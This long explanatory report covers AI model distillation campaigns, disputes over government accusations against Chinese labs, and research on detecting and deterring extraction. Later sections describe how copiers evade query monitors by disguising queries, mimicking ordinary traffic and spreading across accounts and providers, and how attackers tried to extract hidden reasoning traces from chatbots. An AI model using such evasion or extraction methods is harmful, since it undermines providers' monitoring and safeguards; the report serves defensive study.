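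The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is poor evidence of how much the models improved. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had already said the figure covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments.

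### Errors in the advisory's lists

The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Those dates conflict with the list, which includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The list also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, late for "mid-2025".

The problem is worse for the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous when it came out in January 2025. Most of the 12 models didn't exist yet. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time. OpenAI has never sold a model called "GPT-4 Mini", so the agencies probably mean GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini.

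A charitable explanation is that the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3, and wrote "mid-2025" where they should have written "late 2025". DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 until December, so it could have used every model on the list for these later versions. But the agencies don't say which versions they mean, or which model's answers they are accusing DeepSeek of training each one on.

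The list of models that Moonshot exploited without authorisation includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers without an OpenAI account or OpenAI's knowledge. Training on its answers is ordinary distillation with the owner's consent, so it doesn't belong on the list.

Because of these mistakes, the advisory's lists are not reliable proof that a particular Chinese model learned from a particular American one. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot name models and abilities but give no traffic figures and no explanation of how the agencies know. The mistakes don't disprove the campaigns themselves, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts don't depend on the advisory.

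### Who has shown their evidence

Anthropic has explained how it attributed the campaigns in more detail than anyone else. In February it said that details attached to the requests led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. This is strong evidence if accurate, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. Its September report gives internet addresses and domain names for some other operations, such as a network of fake dating apps, so that other companies can look for them. For the distillation campaigns, it gives only account numbers, exchange counts and examples of techniques.

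OpenAI has disclosed less. Johnson notes that it offered no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and declined to say more "for security reasons". That concern is reasonable, since copiers could learn from published evidence what to hide next time. But without that evidence, outsiders have to trust a company that competes with the one it accuses.

Resellers make it harder to identify who is behind a campaign, because one account can carry requests from several customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that finds a suspicious account may therefore learn only which reseller was used, and it needs other clues to work out who sent each request.

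The accusations support each other less than they seem to. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the American investigation, so the agencies may be relying partly on the companies' own evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported, based on their own traffic, that Moonshot was extracting hidden reasoning in the summer of 2026. Two such reports are stronger evidence than one, but both companies compete with Moonshot and share information about such campaigns with other AI developers.

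In August, outside researchers told OpenAI about a vulnerability similar to the one OpenAI says the copiers used. Their report is some independent evidence that the weakness was real, but it doesn't show who exploited it. The clearest public admission of distilling from a rival is still Elon Musk's, about xAI.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most contested accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The agencies repeated the accusation in September, writing that Moonshot had taken "significant" Fable data to train K3.

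The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* that Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied with a joke about the release dates. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days.

Xia's argument is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable's answers, but a weaker one to what the agencies wrote. A developer can add another model's answers during fine-tuning, which takes far less time than the initial training, though two weeks would still be a tight schedule for collecting the data, training on it and testing the result. The argument also assumes that nobody at Moonshot had access to Fable before 1 July.

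Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers were also sceptical. They pointed to a lack of evidence, and some drew attention to K3's technical innovations. Innovation doesn't rule out copying, since a company can design a new architecture and still train it on a rival's answers.

Anthropic, the supposed victim, also offers little support for the accusation that K3 learned from Fable. In its September report, which covers activity it disrupted up to August 2026, Anthropic says only one of the distillation cases involved Fable. It discusses Fable in the case of Zhipu, which gave up because the model's safeguards got in the way. Anthropic also describes ten days of forwarded Moonshot requests, the vast majority of which went to Opus, a different Claude model. Anthropic may have left some cases out, and Moonshot could have bought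 Fable's answers from a reseller. But the public evidence that Moonshot queried Claude on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence that K3 learned from Fable.

### What the Chinese government replied

The Chinese embassy dismissed the April memorandum as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Commerce Ministry responded to the joint advisory on 9 September, saying that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

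The American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They accuse the companies of getting the answers by breaking the terms of use and evading restrictions on access from China, and calling the technique neutral doesn't address that accusation. The ministry's factual objection is harder to dismiss as long as the records behind the accusations stay private.

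## Detecting extraction in the stream of queries

A single extraction query can look exactly like an honest one, but a thousand of them often look different from a thousand honest ones. Suppose a fifth of the questions sent to a chatbot are about medicine, and a copier building a medical surrogate adds enough medical queries to make up 5% of the traffic. A sample of 100 queries would contain, on average, about 20 medical ones without the copier and 24 with the copier. Nobody would notice the difference, because the count typically varies by about four from sample to sample. In a sample of 1,500, the expected count rises from 300 to 360, while chance typically moves it by only about 15.

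Extraction detectors therefore evaluate queries in batches, called windows, from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. But an alarm applies to the whole window and doesn't identify the extraction queries in it.

### PRADA, an early detector

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that researchers at Aalto University in Finland built and tested on image classifiers. They believed it was the first general detector of this kind. For each image a client sends, the detector finds the most similar earlier image from that client that received the same label, and records the distance between the two. Distances between random points in a limited space roughly follow a bell curve, and the researchers expected the same of ordinary images. Copiers at the time had few real images, so they made more by shifting the pixels of old ones by a fixed step, which makes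 the distances cluster around a few values. Once the detector has more than 100 distances, it raises an alarm if they fit a bell curve too poorly.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, soon after the copier ran out of real images, and flagged no ordinary clients. On a model that recognizes traffic signs, the setting that caught every attack also raised many false alarms when a client sent a series of pictures of the same sign, as a car's camera would while approaching it. A copier could also hide the attack among dummy queries, though Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself.

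PRADA works only if the distances between a copier's queries are unusual, and many later copiers' queries don't have this trait. *ES Attack* (2020) describes a method that generates images from random noise, and PRADA detected none of the 300,000 images in its test. *D-ADD* (2025) found only a subtle difference between the scores of malicious and ordinary queries. By May 2025, one of PRADA's authors had written in the slides for *Meta concerns in MLSecPriv* (2025) that existing ways to prevent or detect extraction weren't effective.

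The method also fails on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to English queries. It flagged 51.6% of innocent users' streams and 49.0% of copiers' streams, no better than chance.

### Comparing a window with trusted past traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong published a detector in June 2026 that measures how far a new window of queries differs from past traffic that the provider trusts. It needs no other data and no assumptions about how copiers write their queries.

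A small language model first turns each query into a list of numbers called an embedding. Queries with similar meanings get similar lists, so a question about treating burns is near one about scalds and far from one about tax. A function *k* then scores the similarity of any two queries, giving 1 for identical embeddings and falling towards 0 as they move apart.

The second step compares the window with a batch of trusted queries by a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a window of *m* queries *x* and a trusted batch of *n* queries *y*,

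MMD² = [sum of *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) over all *i* ≠ *j*] / *m*(*m* − 1) + [sum of *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) over all *i* ≠ *j*] / *n*(*n* − 1) − 2 × [sum of *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) over all *i*, *j*] / *mn*

The score is the average similarity within the window, plus the average similarity within the trusted batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both come from the same kind of traffic, all three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 among trusted queries, 0.60 among extraction queries, and 0.30 between the two groups. A window containing only extraction queries then scores 0.60 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.40.

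Mixing in honest queries weakens the signal, because the expected score falls with the square of the extraction share. At a share of 10%, the window in this example scores 0.004, a hundredth of the score for pure extraction. At 5% it scores 0.001. The random error in the score is inversely proportional to the size of the window, so if a copier halves the share, the provider needs about four times as many queries to detect the extraction as reliably.

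The third step sets the threshold without using any examples of extraction. The program compares pairs of trusted batches 1,000 times and takes the score that 95% of these comparisons stay below. It then compares each new window with 20 trusted batches and raises an alarm if the average score exceeds the threshold. When the researchers used a single trusted batch, 5.3% of innocent windows exceeded the threshold, close to the expected 5%. Averaging over several batches removes much of the random error and brings the rate far below that.

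Checking a window of 1,500 queries took about 1.3 seconds in the researchers' timing test, so computing cost is not much of an obstacle.

### What the tests found

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones, using windows of 1,500 queries. They compared it with six older methods, which they adapted to text. The table shows the share of windows flagged by MMD, PRADA and Mahalanobis distance, a method that averages how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic.

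| Extraction share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The averages combine pairings with very different results. Some of the extraction queries were random words or Wikipedia text, as in the experiments of Krishna and colleagues. When extraction queries made up 5% of the traffic to a reading-comprehension model, the detector caught 86% of the windows containing random words but only 4% of those containing Wikipedia text. Wikipedia text had produced the better surrogate in the Krishna experiments, so in this case the more useful queries were also harder to detect.

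The tests probably make detection look easier than it would be for a general chatbot. In 13 of the 14 pairings, the ordinary traffic came from a single academic dataset, such as film reviews or news articles. Encyclopedia text stands out among film reviews, but it would stand out much less in a service that people use for tasks as varied as homework and legal drafting.

A retest in October, by a team that included two of the same researchers, supports this suspicion. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector on two copiers whose traffic consisted entirely of extraction queries. The detector flagged all 20 windows of traffic from the copier that generated queries from templates and follow-up questions. It flagged none of the 20 windows from the other copier, which picked prompts from a ready-made pool, 80% of which came from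 real chatbot conversations.

The team had only four innocent windows for measuring false alarms, so its false positive rate of 0% is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Each window held only 50 queries, which may explain part of the failure. But longer windows can't help against a copier whose queries follow the same pattern as everyone else's, because the expected discrepancy is then zero at any length. Copiers can get close to this by using prompts that real people wrote. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek did so with their own customers' requests. Those requests may still differ from Claude's usual ones in language or subject, which the detector could pick up.

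**Window size.** On five representative pairings, when 5% of the queries in a window were extraction queries, the detector caught 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows. When the share was 10%, it caught 4.8% and 93.6%. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged fewer than 750 queries each, so a provider that tested each account separately would often have too few queries to fill a 1,500-query window. Pooling accounts fills windows quickly but also mixes in queries from honest customers.

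Liu, Guo and Dong also let a copier try to avoid detection by picking queries that resembled ordinary traffic. The target was a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive or negative. At a 5% share, one version of the tactic cut detection from 84% to 70%, and another cut it to 78%. At 10% and above, the detector still caught everything. The disguise also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Since guessing would score about 50%, the surrogate lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. These results are encouraging for defenders, but they come from one small task, and the researchers accept that a more determined copier could do better.

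The method depends on the past traffic being free of extraction queries. If a slow campaign is already running when the provider collects its reference data, the detector treats extraction as normal.

| Extraction share of the reference traffic | False positives | Detection at 5% | Detection at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
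| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When the reference has 5% contamination, a window that contains 5% extraction matches it almost perfectly and passes, while clean windows differ from it and set off alarms. The provider would at least notice that most of its traffic was setting off alarms. Contamination of 1% is more dangerous in practice, because it halves detection of the most diluted campaigns without visibly changing the number of alarms.

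Legitimate traffic also changes over time, for example when a new product launches or students take exams. The provider therefore has to update the reference regularly, and each update could add extraction traffic to it.

### Why most alarms can still be false

Suppose a provider checks 10,000 windows a day, and five of them contain 5% extraction traffic. The detector would raise

false alarms: 9,995 × 0.3% ≈ 30

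true alarms: 5 × 59% ≈ 3

About ten in every eleven alarms would be false, even though the detector clears 99.7% of innocent windows, because innocent windows far outnumber those containing extraction. Mahalanobis distance, which is better at catching diluted extraction, would raise more than 1,400 false alarms a day to catch an average of 3.5 windows instead of three. For a busy service, the false positive rate matters much more than a few extra percentage points in the detection rate.

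The figure of 30 is uncertain. The 0.3% rate works out to six false alarms in 2,100 innocent windows, some of which shared queries. With so few false alarms, the true rate could easily be half or double that, and the difference between academic datasets and real customers adds further uncertainty.

A small team could investigate 33 alarms a day, but automatic bans would be a bad idea. If each window belonged to one customer, the provider would wrongly ban about 11,000 customers a year. Even when an alarm is correct, 95% of the queries in its window are legitimate.

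The provider could reduce chance false alarms by waiting for a second alarm about the same accounts on the next day. If the errors were independent, a false double alarm would occur only about once in 11 days, and the detector would still catch 1.7 of the five extraction windows each day. But the errors probably aren't independent, because an honest customer with unusual queries on Monday, such as a translation agency or a chemistry department, will have them on Tuesday too and could set off a second false alarm.

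### A theoretical limit on watching queries

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer studied observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches all copiers and stops them from reconstructing the model. Karchmer proved that, for some models, an efficient observational defence can't be sound if it meets a basic form of completeness. The result covers models that a decision tree can represent, provided the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.

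The proof builds on a method from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) for disguising queries. Suppose a target takes four bits and outputs whether the number of ones in the first and third positions is odd or even. The copier doesn't know which positions count and wants the answer for 1100 without letting the monitor see that query. The copier already knows that 0110 gives "odd". It adds the two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, and sends the result, 1010, which is all the monitor sees. The target returns "even". Since an odd number must be added to another odd number to give an even one, the copier concludes that 1100 gives "odd".

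In the full method, the copier builds each disguise by adding up a secret selection of random strings that it has already sent, then flipping a few bits. The finished query looks like another random string, so a monitor that accepts an honest client whose queries look random must also accept the copier. For more complicated targets, the copier can't recover each answer separately, but it can combine many answers to approximate a decision tree.

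All this assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The solver sees random strings of bits, each marked "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones at some secret positions, but some of the marks are wrong. Ordinary algebra would reveal the positions if all the marks were right, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the problem. Karchmer's proof needs a stronger assumption, that the problem stays hard even for algorithms with far more time than an efficient one would take. If that is false, the proof fails, although this wouldn't by itself give anyone a working defence.

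The result is an obstacle to a guarantee for small classifiers, such as a credit-scoring tree. It applies less to real traffic, where the features of each input are related. An applicant generated from random bits might be 19 years old with 30 years of work experience, and a lender could reject such applications. Karchmer extended the disguise to some inputs that aren't uniformly random, but only if their features are independent of each other and the model depends on very few of them. The proof doesn't cover large language models, where a stream of random characters would be easy to spot.

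Detectors may still be useful in practice, because the theorem shows only that some copier can always get past one, not that most will. A copier that counts as "efficient" in this kind of theory may also need more queries than a real one could afford. And the theorem covers only what a provider can learn from the queries, not from knowing who sent them.

### Signals beyond the text

Liu, Guo and Dong used only the text of queries, but they point out that a real service could add timing, account details and usage limits. These signals would help most in deciding which accounts to test together.

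In the earlier example, a copier's 1,000 accounts each send 33 queries a day, so one account would need about 45 days to fill a window of 1,500. If the provider pools all its traffic and handles 10 million queries a day, the copier's queries make up 0.33% of the total, far too little to detect. But if the provider notices that the accounts share payment cards, devices or internet addresses, it can test them as a separate group. Their 33,000 daily queries would then fill 22 windows with only extraction traffic.

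Finding linked accounts first also reduces the share of alarms that are false. Suppose shared payment details lead the provider to 100 groups of accounts, five of which belong to copiers. At the rates in the June tests, the detector would flag all five and wrongly flag 0.3 of the other 95 on average. About 95% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 9% in the earlier example. The real figure would be lower, because linked accounts often belong to a company or university department whose queries are unusual for innocent reasons. A copier whose prompts match ordinary ones would still pass the text test, leaving only the links between accounts as evidence.

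Each kind of link has its own weakness:

- **Payment.** A reseller can use a different stolen card for each account, and the provider may then learn of the fraud only when the cards' owners complain.
- **Network and device.** Thousands of honest people can share one internet address through a university, a mobile network or a VPN. Copiers can spread their traffic over many addresses.
- **Usage against subscription.** This check, which the American agencies recommend, can expose a team that shares one person's plan. Activity around the clock used to be a good sign that no single person was behind an account. It is a weaker one now that honest customers leave AI agents running overnight.
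- **Coordinated changes.** Accounts that start or stop together, or switch models together as MiniMax's did, probably have one operator. Copiers can add random delays, but then they collect answers more slowly.

A copier can weaken all of these by using several providers. If it divides a campaign equally among four services of similar size, its share of the traffic at each is a quarter of what it would be at a single service, and the expected MMD score is a sixteenth. It helps if providers share records, as the agencies also recommend, because one may recognise a card or address that another has already linked to a copier.

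### What this monitoring costs in privacy

The detector needs customers' questions, though not the model's answers, and those questions can include medical worries, unpublished research and company secrets. Storing embeddings instead of text protects this information only partly. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues showed that short texts can often be reconstructed exactly from their embeddings. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend collecting as little data as possible and limiting who can see it and how long it is kept. They also recommend human review before any enforcement and a clear way for customers to appeal.

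A provider that links accounts by matching cards, devices and addresses may learn which customers live together, or that someone has a work account and a private one they wanted to keep separate. Requiring proof of identity ends anonymous use for people with good reasons to want it, such as journalists or dissidents. Providers can limit this harm by requiring proof only from customers they suspect, as Anthropic does.

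Sharing records with competitors carries the greatest risk for an innocent customer, because one company's mistake can lock that person out of several services. Companies sometimes exchange hashes, which are scrambled versions of identifiers, to find matches without revealing the originals. Hashing gives little protection to older (IPv4) internet addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and anyone can hash every one and look up the match. Some cryptographic protocols reveal only the entries that two lists have in common. These would be a better choice, but they can't correct an entry that was wrong when it was added. To deal with such errors, providers would also need to share the reason for each suspicion and any later correction.

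## Making answers less useful to a copier, and proving a copy afterwards

A provider that can't tell copiers from customers can still change the answers that both receive. It may try to make the answers worse as training data, or it may add a hidden statistical mark, called a provenance signal, that a surrogate can pick up in training and the owner can look for later. Either method can work without the other. For example, a surrogate can carry a clear mark and still be an excellent copy.

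### Withholding or falsifying probabilities

The simplest restriction is to return less information with each answer, as OpenAI and Google did after researchers recovered part of a model's final layer. Copiers may then need many more queries, but the model also becomes less useful to customers who want to know how certain a prediction is.

An owner can also return falsified probabilities. Diao and colleagues describe three ways to do this for classifiers. A 2019 method calculates the distortion that most misdirects the copier's training. A 2020 method gives wrong predictions only for inputs unlike those the model was built for, such as the unrelated photographs that some copiers send. A 2021 method retrains the model to spread the probability it gives to wrong classes evenly among them, so a copier can't tell which classes look alike.

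To see how this works, suppose a copier trains on full probabilities. Each training step then changes the surrogate's logit for a class in proportion to

push = probability returned − surrogate's probability

A hospital's X-ray model rates an image 70% "fracture", 25% "old injury" and 5% "healthy". The owner swaps the last two numbers before returning the scores. The copier's surrogate model has already learned to answer "fracture" but can't yet rank the alternatives.

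| Class | True | Returned | Surrogate | Push from true answer | Push from returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Old injury | 25% | 5% | 15% | +10 | −10 |
| Healthy | 5% | 25% | 15% | −10 | +10 |

The top answer is the same, so a customer who uses only the label notices nothing. But a surrogate trained on the percentages moves in exactly the wrong direction on the other two classes. The percentages also mislead a doctor who reads them, because the service now reports a one-in-four chance that the patient is healthy when the model's own estimate is one in twenty. The copier can easily avoid this by ignoring the percentages and training on the labels, which are still right, although that takes more queries.

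### Text that teaches less

Chatbots mostly return text alone, so their owners have to change the words. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to do this while the model is writing. The owner keeps a small proxy model as a stand-in for the copier's surrogate, and makes a second version of it whose weights are shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, for example, maths. If the worsened version finds a token more likely than the original does, then training on that token would tend to move a surrogate in the same bad direction. The target therefore favours such tokens:

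score = log *q* + λ × (log *p*′ − log *p*) / ε

Here *q* is the target's probability for the token, *p* and *p*′ are those of the original and worsened proxies, ε is the size of the shift, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose two words would continue a solution equally well, and the target normally picks the first word 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the second term adds 1 to the second word's score, the target picks that word 64% of the time.

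A larger λ makes the text less useful to the copier, but it also makes the target produce words it would otherwise rarely use, so customers get worse answers. The method also relies on the proxy resembling the copier's surrogate, which the owner never sees. DOGe, another 2025 method, avoids running a proxy for every answer by retraining the target's last layer so that its normal output misleads a surrogate.

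Owners can also alter the text after the model has written it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes modifying reasoning traces to make them less useful for training and to embed a mark. If a second model does the rewriting, every answer takes longer and costs more, and any error it introduces reaches the customer. Ding, Cui and colleagues think brief summaries withhold too much, so in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) they look for rewritten traces that people can still follow and check.

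Diao and colleagues control the random numbers a language model uses to pick each token, without changing the model's probabilities. Normally every reply uses fresh random numbers. Under their method, the provider calculates them from the meaning of the query and how many times that account has asked something similar. One customer's replies stay as varied as before, but if a copier has 50 accounts ask the same question for the first time, all 50 get the same answer.

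In the simplest version of their theory, a surrogate learns no more from 50 accounts with 1,000 queries each than from one account with 1,000 queries. The limit on how much worse the surrogate does on new queries is then about seven times looser (the square root of 50) than with 50,000 independent answers. In practice, a copier who never repeats a question should lose much less, because the same random numbers give different answers to different prompts. The team reports that three open models learned less maths and programming from a large Qwen model under this defence. Individual customers lose nothing, but two colleagues who ask the same question to get a second opinion might get the same answer.

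### Wrong answers, and true ones that lead nowhere

An owner can also plant errors in the model's answers. Jiang tested this and other changes in DistillGuard (March 2026) against the simple copier described earlier, who trains on whatever answers come back.

Jiang tried nine defence settings. In three, a smaller model paraphrased the answers with increasing freedom. In another three, wrong answers replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the originals. The target model wrote these after being told to solve the problem but reach the wrong result, so they looked genuine. Of the last three settings, one removed the working and two cut answers off, at 512 and 1,024 tokens. The table gives the strongest version of each defence.

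| Defence | Surrogate: maths | Surrogate: programming | Surrogate: conversation (out of 10) | Average loss of quality for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Most of the differences are too small to matter. A change of 1.2 percentage points on the maths test is six problems, and a change of 2.4 points on the programming test is four. Paraphrasing fails because a correct answer is still correct when reworded. The paraphraser also broke some of the code it rewrote, so the accuracy of the programs customers received fell by about a tenth.

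Replacing answers with wrong ones harmed customers far more than the copier. With 30% replaced, the maths accuracy of the answers customers received fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the surrogate's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The copier didn't check the answers, and could have reduced its loss by doing so, since checking is easy in maths and programming. Altering answers only for suspected copiers, as the American agencies advise, would spare most customers, but when most alarms are false, most people who received altered answers would be innocent.

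Removing the working is the only defence in the table with a large effect, and I would be cautious about that figure too.

The maths accuracy of what customers received fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working should not have made correct final answers wrong, because the target had already written it out. The deletion probably damaged many of the final answers too. If so, the surrogate trained on a lot of broken answers, and the result exaggerates both the protection and the loss of accuracy. A commercial service that lets its model reason in private and then returns a complete answer wouldn't lose accuracy this way.

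In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) plant true but useless knowledge in a service's answers. For each field, they build a web of 1,500 obscure topics, such as obsolete medical theories, and keep a topic only if training on it barely changes a test model's scores. When an account looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence to its answers that mentions one of these topics. If the copier's software picks its next questions from previous answers, it then asks about that topic, gets an answer that mentions others, and wastes more and more of its query budget.

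Each query gets a suspicion score, and answers start to include irrelevant sentences when the score exceeds 0.6. The score starts at 0.20. A query of eight or more tokens adds 0.15, words such as "explain" or "define" add as much as 0.15, and a long session adds as much as 0.35. If the provider assumes a budget of 1,000 queries, a session full of long "explain" questions exceeds 0.6 at the 143rd. A student revising for an exam could also exceed 0.6, but the only effect would be the irrelevant sentences.

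The defence lowered the surrogates' agreement with the target by 6.2% on average, with no loss of accuracy for ordinary users. The gain is modest and depends on how the copier works. A copier can delay the trap by splitting the queries into many short sessions, and one who works through a fixed list of prompts has little reason to follow the planted topics.

### The same defences against different copiers

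Jiang tested one copier, while Liu and colleagues compared six in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026). All six saw only text, and most drew their queries from the ready-made pool of 100,000 prompts described earlier. Each copier had 1,000 queries. The target was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the surrogate started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model.

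| Attack | How the copier trains the surrogate | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Directly on the answers | 61.1% | 0.34 |
| SODA | To prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.34 |
| Model Leeching | On bare answers, without the surrounding text | 61.1% | 0.07 |
| QEDKS | On answers to template and follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.35 |
| LoRD | By repeatedly comparing its attempts with the target's answers | 57.4% | 0.29 |
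| GAD | Against a second model that tries to tell it from the target | 55.8% | 0.15 |

Accuracy is the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Similarity, a form of fidelity for open-ended text, compares the surrogate's replies with the target's on 3,000 other prompts. A similarity of 1 means a near-perfect match, and unrelated sentences score about 0. The more elaborate training methods did no better overall. Model Leeching produced a surrogate that was as accurate as the best ones, but its replies did not resemble the target's.

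The team also gave four of the copiers 100 and 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Accuracy: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

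A hundred times as many answers brought almost no extra accuracy, and the share of repeated four-word sequences in the SeqKD surrogate's replies rose from 12% to 46%. Other researchers got large gains from distillation. The copying here was probably poor, because the surrogate was already a capable chat model and the team didn't adjust its training settings when using more answers. If the defence tests had the same problem, there was little copied ability for the defences to remove.

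For those tests, the team switched to Qwen models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters and kept the budget at 1,000 queries. The ten defences were three query detectors, three methods of making answers less useful, three provenance signals and one lineage test, which compares finished models. The team tested no defence against all six attacks, and tested the detectors against only two. SEAT, which looks for similar queries, flagged all of QEDKS's batches but only 5% of SeqKD's, much the same results as the MMD detector described earlier. The methods of making answers less useful were tested against three attacks, and changed the surrogate's accuracy by the following number of percentage points.

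| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine results is large, and differences of less than a point could easily be chance. Trace rewriting lowered accuracy every time, but always by less than one point. Unlike Jiang, the team didn't measure the downsides of these defences for customers. Both studies suggest that rewording answers while keeping them correct does little to stop a copier.

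### OpenAI's case for hiding exact traces

There is better evidence for withholding reasoning traces. OpenAI shows customers only summaries, and in November 2026 it published an experiment on how much difference that makes. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the experiment. A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI then trained two surrogates from the same starting model, one on summaries of the reasoning and the other on the exact traces, and gave both a little reinforcement learning afterwards. Both surrogates took two tests of security skills, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

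| Test | Stage | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for surrogates that could use about 520,000 tokens of reasoning. With about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning. Surrogates trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and those trained on exact traces scored 13.6%, possibly because a surrogate trained on long traces learns to reason at length and runs out of tokens.

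So a surrogate learns more from exact traces, at least when it has space to use what it learned. The comparison doesn't show how much a copier loses when a provider hides the traces, because the copier doesn't have to train on the summaries directly. In maths experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, traces invented from summaries worked about as well as real ones, though that result may not carry over to security work.

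Hiding traces also works only if copiers can't recover them. In the July campaign, copiers moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had a model write it out as readable text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. It also trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning and added classifiers that check prompts and outputs. The output checks cover the values the model passes to external tools, where reasoning could otherwise leak unnoticed.

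| Reasoning that the attack tries to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The percentages are average success rates in OpenAI's own tests. Six AI models played the attacker, adapting their tactics to the target's responses and using only information available to an outside user. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two columns, so the safeguards may not account for all of the improvement. The tests cover only attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and a copier can train on ordinary answers and summaries without extracting it.

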